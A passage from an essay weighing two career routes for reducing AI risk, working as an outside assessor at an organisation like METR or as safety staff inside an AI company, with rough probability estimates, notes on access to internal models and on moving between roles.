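The table, in which assessors are quickest, leaves out the time it takes to become one. Suppose someone needs six months to get hired by an organisation like METR, another six to get a post inside a company, and three to produce a report. If the decisive period has a 20% chance of arriving each year, they have a 76% chance of reporting in time, against 57% for the employee who needs 2.5 years. At 40% a year, the figures are 53% and 28%. The assessor is therefore 1.3 times as likely to be in time in the first case and 1.9 times in the second. Assuming both are equally likely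 to get into position, the employee's route is still better if executives are more than 1.3 times (or, in the second case, 1.9 times) as likely to act on a trusted colleague's advice as on an assessor's report. They may well be, particularly when the advice is to do something expensive.

Six months is also an optimistic estimate of the wait for a post. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI, while a single company may employ hundreds of safety staff. These organisations will probably send people who already have a track record, and OpenAI can turn individuals down. An unknown applicant would gain some credibility from METR's reputation, but would have to earn METR's trust first.

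Outside assessors can examine more than one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An employee who spends two years earning trust at one company benefits much less from that trust if the decision that matters is made at another.

People can change routes later, but moving out of a company may be harder than moving in. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of people who have worked for an AI company, especially if they still own shares in it. Beth Barnes moved from OpenAI to METR, but she did so by founding it. An assessor who joined a company would arrive with a reputation, so would be trusted sooner. However, OpenAI's rules for its assessors include "cool off periods", so those assessors may not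 be able to move straight away.
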